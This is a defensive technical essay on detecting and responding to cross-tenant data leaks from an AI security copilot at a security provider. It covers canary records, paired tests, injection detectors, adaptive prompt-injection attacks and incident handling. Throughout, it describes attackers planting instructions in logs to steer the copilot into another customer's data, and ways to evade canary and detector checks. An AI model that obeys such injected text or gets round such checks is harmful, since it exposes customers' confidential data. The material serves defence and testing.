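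An answer loses its label when an analyst copies and pastes it. If she reads an answer marked {provider} in her console and pastes a sentence from it into B's ticket, the ticket system receives only plain text. The provider could give the copilot a button that inserts an answer with its label, so that the ticket system can refuse it. The provider could also have software compare new ticket text with the restricted answers she has recently seen, which would catch a pasted sentence but probably not one she typed from memory. The log would at least record that she had read a restricted answer about the same domain six minutes before she edited the ticket.

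### One session per tenant

A provider can avoid most of this tracking by giving each customer a separate session with no shared memory. If the analyst's sign-in also covers only that customer, the copilot has no other customer's data to leak. The provider then has to set up thirty workspaces correctly instead of labelling millions of records correctly. It still has to keep out feeds that its licences don't let it show to B.

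Tenants can have separate sessions on the same model. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) gave each tenant its own model, and no attack prompt extracted another tenant's data, though the test didn't cover shared logs or database passwords. Arceo and Narsing argue that one model can safely serve all tenants if only permitted records enter its prompts. A provider with thirty customers and three models would then need three deployments instead of ninety.

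The larger drawback is that the copilot can't detect patterns across customers. To find out who else has contacted the intruder's domain, the analyst would have to ask in 29 other sessions, which would take almost 15 minutes at half a minute each. She would do that for a serious incident but not for every odd domain. She would also miss some attacks altogether. For example, if thirty customers each had one failed login from the same address within an hour, it would probably be a campaign, but each login would look unremarkable on its own.

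Ordinary software can recover part of this. A program could compare indicators across all customers each night and send any matches, labelled {provider}, to the provider's console. No language model would read the logs, so planted text couldn't steer the comparison. The program would find a shared domain or file hash but miss two intrusions that resemble each other only in method, which a language model might notice. To look for those, the provider would still need a cross-customer session cut off from the ticket system.

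Neither arrangement would be allowed to use A's report, because A gave it to the provider for use only on A's own network. An ownership label doesn't capture that restriction, since it records who may see the data but not how they may use it. To compare A's report with B's logs, even privately, the provider would need A's permission, preferably obtained in the contract before any intrusion.

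## Canary records, paired tests and alarms

A provider can look for leaks even when a copilot's labels are wrong or it keeps none. It can put fictitious records in bank A's data and check whether they turn up at company B, or run B's session with and without A's data and compare the answers. Either method can show that A's data reached B. The provider can also scan what the copilot reads for injected instructions and watch for searches that don't fit the incident, but those alarms show only that something suspicious happened.

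### Canary records

A canary record is a fictitious record that only one tenant holds. With A's agreement, the provider adds some to A's workspace, such as a report on an intrusion that never happened or a domain that no attacker uses, and keeps a private list of them. Software then searches every other tenant's answers and tickets for anything on the list. A match proves a leak, because B couldn't have found a domain that the provider made up in its own logs or in a public article, as it could one of the intruder's real domains.

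The search also works on old tickets. If A's workspace had contained canaries in January, the auditor could have searched for them in December, after the logs had expired.

Suppose a share c of A's records are canaries and a leak exposes m records at random. The chance that at least one of them is a canary is about

P = 1 − (1 − c)^m.

| Records leaked | 1% of records are canaries | 5% of records are canaries |
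|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 300 | 95% | Nearly 100% |

Canaries are therefore likely to catch a software fault that leaks hundreds of records, but will probably miss a single leaked line. If canaries make up 1% of records, leaking one line a week for a year would give about a 41% chance of at least one match. That share is realistic. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) suggests the same rate, or 100 marked documents in 10,000, for owners who want to know whether someone has trained a model on their data.

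### Why a leak can miss the canaries

The formula assumes that records leak at random, but a search returns the records closest to the query, and an attacker can direct it at particular records. *Systematization of Knowledge* describes a tenant who words a query to closely match another tenant's documents. When the copilot searches A's workspace for the intruder's domain, it will find A's alert about that domain but probably not an invented report about someone else.

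In *SentinelRAG*, Kwok, Yang and colleagues (2026) plant invented facts, or canaries, in a database so that its owner can later prove that someone copied it. They want ordinary users never to see these canaries. In one test, they ran every available ordinary query and checked which documents ever appeared in the top five results. In a collection of web passages, 1 of the 50 canaries (2%) appeared, compared with about 13% of the genuine documents. In a financial collection, 3 of 50 canaries (6%) appeared, compared with 40% of the genuine documents. In a small medical collection, the canaries were more likely to appear than the genuine documents, at 39 of 50 (78%) compared with 68%.

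If a canary is a sixth as likely to leak as a real record, the chance of catching a 300-record leak falls from 95% to about 39%.

The provider is more likely to detect a leak if it puts canaries next to the information that matters. Suppose one of the 20 domains in A's report is fictitious. An answer that repeats five of them at random has a 25% chance of including it, and an answer that repeats the whole list is certain to. But the answer in the bank example mentions only one domain, a real one, and a date in March, so this canary wouldn't detect the leak either.

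A false detail attached to the real domain, such as an invented sighting, would be more likely to leak with it. Kwok and colleagues tested an earlier system that links real things to invented facts, and it reduced correct answers on two reasoning tests by 5.3% and 8.5%. An invented sighting could also send analysts at A looking for an intrusion that never happened.

An invented name for the intruder would be safer. If A's team refers to him by a name it uses nowhere else, that name can appear beside his real domains in A's records without misleading anyone. A model summarising those records may well repeat the name, since it identifies the intruder. The provider would have to keep the name out of its work for other customers.

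### Canaries that survive a summary

A copilot rewrites most of what it retrieves, so a canary must still be detectable after rewriting. *ContextLeak* (2025) audits leaks from a model's prompt using canaries made of random characters, rare words or false facts.

Random strings are the easiest canaries to search for. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that inserts them into every passage as the software retrieves it and stops the answer if one appears. This detected 98.2% of plain attempts to copy out a database. Detection fell to 51.8% when attackers told the model to omit the strings and to 23.4% when they told it to disguise them. Running each request a second time, with an instruction to print the strings, raised detection back to at least 94%, because their absence from that run suggests that someone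 has suppressed them. The defence takes about 1.9 times as much computation as an unprotected system.

This design puts a canary in every retrieved passage, which solves the coverage problem, but it would still guard poorly against the leak into B's ticket. Ordinary questions set off a false alarm at most 0.15% of the time, even though the answers drew on marked passages. The model evidently drops the strings when it answers normally, and it would drop them from a leaked sentence too. Xie and colleagues designed the method to stop bulk copying and don't claim that it protects individual facts.

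*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested a simpler check, canary words, in two open-source tools, Vigil and Rebuff. Both tools put a secret word next to the system prompt. With default settings, neither detected any of the prompt leaks, because the model left the word out of its answers.

Invented facts survive rewording better than a watermark based on word choice. Kwok and colleagues had another model reword the retrieved text before the copilot's model answered. In the medical collection, 47 of 50 invented facts were detectable before the rewording and 45 after. The web passages did worst, with the number of detectable facts falling from 39 to 26. Detection of the watermark fell to the level of chance.

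Very odd canaries can also be counterproductive. *The Canary's Echo* (2025), which studies text written by models trained on private data, found that a canary with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending left a clearer trace than one that was unusual throughout. An invented intrusion report should therefore read like A's other reports and end with something distinctive. Such a report is also more likely to get through import software. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025), training-data filters removed random strings and repeated templates but missed invented facts in varied wording.

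The search also has to allow for changes to the planted text. Analysts often put brackets around the dot in a domain to prevent accidental clicks, and an exact-match search then misses it. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) strips everything except letters and digits from an answer before searching it for planted secrets, and also decodes one common encoding. Detecting an invented fact requires a model or a person to compare meanings, and either will sometimes report a false match.

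### Secrecy and blocklists

Juels (2013) discusses two properties of decoys in computer security, indistinguishability and secrecy. Both are hard to achieve here because the intruder knows which domains are his and will recognise a fictitious one in a report about himself. By then, the report is in B's ticket, where the provider's search can find it. But his next injected instruction could list his own domains and ask which of them A has seen, and the answer would contain no canary.

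The provider should keep its list of canaries where the copilot can't search it. A's analysts need a way to check a single domain against the list, or they may spend an afternoon investigating a canary as if it were a real threat.

A fictitious indicator can also end up in real defences. A's security tools may turn new indicators into blocking rules, and A may pass them to a sharing group whose members do the same. In 2010, the antivirus company Kaspersky created 20 harmless programs, added false detections for ten of them to its own product and uploaded them to VirusTotal, a site that shows how many products flag a file. *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a post on a rival's blog, WeLiveSecurity, reports Kaspersky's claim that up to 14 other vendors were flagging those files ten days later, but adds that several vendors flagged only one or two. The head of another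 rival, Dr.Web, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both his company and Kaspersky had tried ways to expose vendors who copied others blindly.

The safest canaries do no harm if somebody blocks them. The provider can register a domain and leave it unused, or take the hash of a random file that it never gives to anyone. Network addresses are riskier because another company may use them later. Ordinary code should also remove canaries whenever A's indicators go to a blocking tool or a sharing group.

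Because the provider owns the domain, any lookup reaches a server it controls, so the provider may learn of a leak that never appeared in a ticket. Automated scanners also look up new domains, so a lookup alone doesn't prove a leak.

### Paired tests

A canary in A's live data reveals a leak only after it happens, but a provider can also test for leaks. Patel (2026), who runs a security-testing company, recommends creating two test tenants, putting a unique random string in each, and asking questions from one to see whether the other's string appears. He recommends repeating the test on every release because a change to the model, the prompt or the index can reopen a gap. The test takes few resources and gives a clear pass or fail, but it misses leaks in which the model rewords the record and drops the string.

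A paired test can catch that leak. The tester runs B's session twice, keeping the question, B's logs and any injected text the same and changing only A's data. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, B's answer depends on A's data, which is the definition of a leak.

The tester should replace A's records with others of the same length so the context window stays equally full. She should also change every other tenant's private records, in case customer C holds a report with the same fact.

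Matched copies are useful in detector research for the same reason. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether an injection is present. With unmatched pages, a detector could score well by learning the topics or style of attacked pages rather than recognizing injections.

Answers also vary because the software picks tokens at random. Some services let the caller fix the random choices, but small rounding differences on a busy server can still change a token. The tester has to run each version many times to tell chance differences from those caused by the change between versions.

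Suppose the tester wants to know whether the answer links the domain to a known intruder. Runs without A's data show how often the model makes that link anyway, a baseline rate p₀. If the link appears in k of n runs with A's data, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) p₀^i (1 − p₀)^(n−i), summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. Kwok and colleagues use this test to decide whether someone has copied a database. With a baseline of 2% and a 1% limit on false positives, three matches in ten runs are enough. With a baseline of 30%, it takes eight.

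The baseline is much lower for canaries about invented things. Kwok and colleagues asked each unmarked system 200 questions, and the models gave a matching answer at most 1% of the time for these canaries, compared with up to 29% for canaries that linked real things. It therefore helps to put canaries about invented things in A's data for the paired test.

A tester who doesn't know which fact to look for can compare whole answers. She runs the session 20 times with A's data and 20 times without, and software scores how similar each pair of answers is. If A's data has no effect, answers from different groups should be about as similar as answers from the same group. The software then shuffles all 40 answers into two random groups thousands of times. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles produce a gap between same-group and cross-group similarity as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation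 for the difference.

This comparison can easily miss a rare leak, because one bad answer in 20 barely changes the averages. If injected text works in 5% of runs, 20 runs have a 64% chance of including at least one success, and 59 runs are needed for a 95% chance. A clean result should therefore come with a margin of error. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports results this way for AI agents that share a memory. Of 164 searches for memories that the searcher shouldn't have seen, 43.9% returned one, with a 95% confidence interval from 36.5% to 51.6%. Another test found no leaks between separate fleets of agents in 80 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.5%.

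Paired tests cover only the questions and injected texts that somebody tried. They can't show what happened on 10 January, although an investigator who still has the records can run a paired test to check a suspicious answer. A provider could run them on live sessions by repeating some of B's questions with credentials that cover only B, but if it can do that for every question, it should use those credentials in the first place.

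### Injection detectors and the base rate

An injection detector reads text on its way into the copilot and estimates whether it contains instructions aimed at a model. Its usefulness depends heavily on how rare leaks are. Take a large provider whose copilot gives 200,000 answers a month, ten of which leak another customer's data because of injected text. If the detector catches 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other answers, then

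true alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms = 199,990 × 0.001 ≈ 200.

About 4% of the alarms are real. If checking each alarm takes ten minutes, somebody would work 35 hours a month to find nine leaks, which a large provider might well accept. A provider with 1,000 answers a week would get only about four false alarms a month.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is optimistic. Chen and colleagues tested detectors on web pages in three text formats. The table applies the detectors' false-alarm rates to 200,000 answers. The share of attacks caught is an estimate based on their published accuracy figures.

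| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms on clean pages | False alarms a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | About 96% | 13.8–15.1% | 27,600–30,200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 78% | 3.8–4.8% | 7,500–9,700 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model trained for the task | 92–98% | 1.4–7.4% | 2,700–14,800 |

The clean pages were copies of attacked ones and contained ordinary instructions, such as button labels, that can look like injections. A typical log entry has fewer of these, so the false-alarm rates could be lower in a SOC. But an answer may draw on 20 records, and the detector has to check each one. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of records, and these errors are independent, about 2% of answers will contain a flagged record, or roughly 4,000 false alarms a month instead of 200.

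Even a correct alarm shows only that somebody attempted an injection. Most attempts may leak nothing, and the detector misses leaks caused by software faults because they involve no injection.

### Attackers who adapt

Detection rates usually come from tests with fixed attack texts, but the intruder at B can read the tickets and revise his text. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of revision on seven agents, using injections taken mostly from real websites. In their original wording, the injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. Software then rewrote each failed injection using feedback from the agent, for up to 64 attempts in all. The success rate rose to 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.8% and 95.4% against the other five.

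An attacker seeking a cross-tenant leak may only need to change an answer. Revised attacks with that kind of goal succeeded 40.6% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 81.4% against GPT-5.5. Attacks that required the agent to change something in an application succeeded much less often, at 7.9% and 28.5%.

The intruder at B sees only what reaches a ticket, so he would get less feedback than the rewriting software did and would probably succeed less often.

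Even so, a detector probably wouldn't stop a persistent attacker, judging by earlier studies of detectors and other defences:

- *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) got past every detector it tested, even several in combination. One successful text looked like a routine note about a file on a cloud drive.
- *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises success rates above 90% for adaptive attacks on two filters, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor. It also warns that an attacker can inject instructions into a detector that is itself a language model.
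- *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks beat all eight published defences more than half the time.
- *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the most successful attack against each defence on one small model. The average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success even against a stronger model. *Adaptive Evaluation* cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attack success rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If the attempts were independent, success would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so a model that resists early attempts is somewhat more likely to resist later ones. This gives limited protection when an attacker can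 add log entries without effort.

*The Attacker Moves Second* still recommends detectors as one layer of defense because they block unsophisticated attacks. Many of the people who write to a public website's logs will be unsophisticated. Chen and colleagues also found that, in a separate test, models had flagged as attacks 74% of the injections they followed. A separate check can therefore stop some attacks that the copilot's own model would follow.

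Checking the output may work better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks against nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary code to check each answer before delivery, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter needs a list of specific items to look for. The provider could list canaries and file hashes that occur only in A's report, but a paraphrase of the report would still get through.

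### Behavioural alarms

A behavioural alarm is triggered by what the copilot does, regardless of how the text is worded. In the bank example, the provider could raise an alarm when the copilot searches another customer's workspace during a session about an incident at B, or when it calls a tool after reading untrusted text.

The rule about untrusted text is too broad. Outsiders write part of almost every log, so most follow-up searches would break it. A better version raises an alarm only if the call names a customer, workspace or tool that appears in neither the analyst's question nor the incident record. When the copilot moves from B's logs to A's workspace in the step-by-step trace, it breaks both rules before anything has leaked.

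Neither rule catches a leak that needs no unusual call. For example, A's details may still be in the conversation from earlier in the day, or one search of a shared index may return every customer's records. The rules also produce false alarms when an analyst deliberately looks for the same intruder at several customers. If she declared the search beforehand, the software could ignore it.

Combining alarms reduces the base-rate problem. Suppose a behavioural rule catches 80% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of other answers. If its mistakes are independent of the detector's, requiring both alarms gives

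true alarms = 10 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 7

false alarms = 199,990 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 2.

The provider would miss about three leaks a month instead of one, but most alarms would be real. It is doubtful that the two checks are independent, since an unusual investigation could confuse both at once. It would be sensible to treat an alarm from both checks as urgent and still review a sample of the alarms from only one.

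These rules need a record of tool calls, which many providers don't have. Patel advises watching tool calls as well as answers, because a safety filter may keep an injected instruction out of the answer while the software still acts on it. Providers without such a record can still get some information from Microsoft's audit data. *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR* (Lepakshi, 2025) explains how to query the use of Microsoft 365 Copilot through the CloudAppEvents table. The table includes the time, user, application and type of action, provided the organisation has connected the right service. Like Security Copilot's basic audit records, it leaves out the text of prompts and responses.

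| What the alarm needs to know | Where a provider could look |
|---|---|
| Who used the copilot, and when | Audit metadata |
| What the answer contained | Captured text in Purview, if somebody turned it on |
| Which incident the analyst was working on | The ticket system |
| Which workspace the copilot searched | That workspace's query log, if the customer keeps one |
| Whether injected text came before the search | The copilot's own record of tool calls, if the vendor supplies it |

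A provider can therefore query the audit metadata for everyone who used the copilot at 10:14, but not for every session about B that searched A. It could approximate the second query by matching times across logs. If A's query log shows the analyst's account searching for the domain at 10:14, and the ticket system shows that she had an incident open at B and none at A, somebody should ask her about the search. The match wouldn't show whether she or the copilot chose to search A. The logs may also belong to different tenants, so the provider needs permission to combine them.

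### When an alarm fires

The provider should first preserve the evidence, before it reaches a retention limit or a colleague deletes it while trying to help. It needs the ticket from B with its edit history, the list of accounts that opened the ticket, and the log entries from B that the copilot read. It also needs the record from A that may have leaked, the permissions on that record at the time, and the log of searches from A. It should save the copilot session and any tool calls as well. The provider should keep the evidence from A and B in separate case files, since a combined file that both customers could read would be another leak.

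It should then stop sessions for B from reaching A's data and pause any feature that lets the copilot write to tickets. Once it has a copy, it can remove the leaked sentence. Staff should discuss this by phone or in a system that B's accounts can't open, because the intruder may be reading B's tickets.

After a canary match, an investigator only has to rule out that A or the provider released the canary some other way. A detector's alarm is much weaker evidence of a leak and needs more checking. A paired test, with and without A's record, can help show whether the answer depended on that record.

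The provider has to list the exact facts in the answer and everyone who could have read them. Some people may have read them without opening the ticket, because many ticket systems email new comments to everyone following a case, and someone may have exported the ticket or copied it into a report. If the logs don't show who opened the ticket, the provider should assume that every account with access did, including the one the intruder stole. It should also search all thirty customers' logs for the same injected text, because an attacker who tried it at B may have tried it elsewhere.

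The owner needs to know quickly, even while some of this is uncertain. The provider should tell A which domains and dates leaked, when they leaked, what kind of people could have read them and whether those people may have included an intruder. If the record came from a vendor's feed or a sharing group, that source also needs to know.

The notice can itself leak information. The break-in at B is B's information, so the provider can't name B to A without B's permission, and it can't tell B whose report appeared in the ticket unless A agrees. Both contracts should specify what the provider may disclose in this situation. The provider can always tell B that its logs contained injected text and that someone may be reading its tickets.

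If A is notified quickly, it can stop relying on the leaked domains and look for the intruder's other tools before he replaces them. If the alarms for those domains then stop, A's team will know not to take this as a sign he has left.
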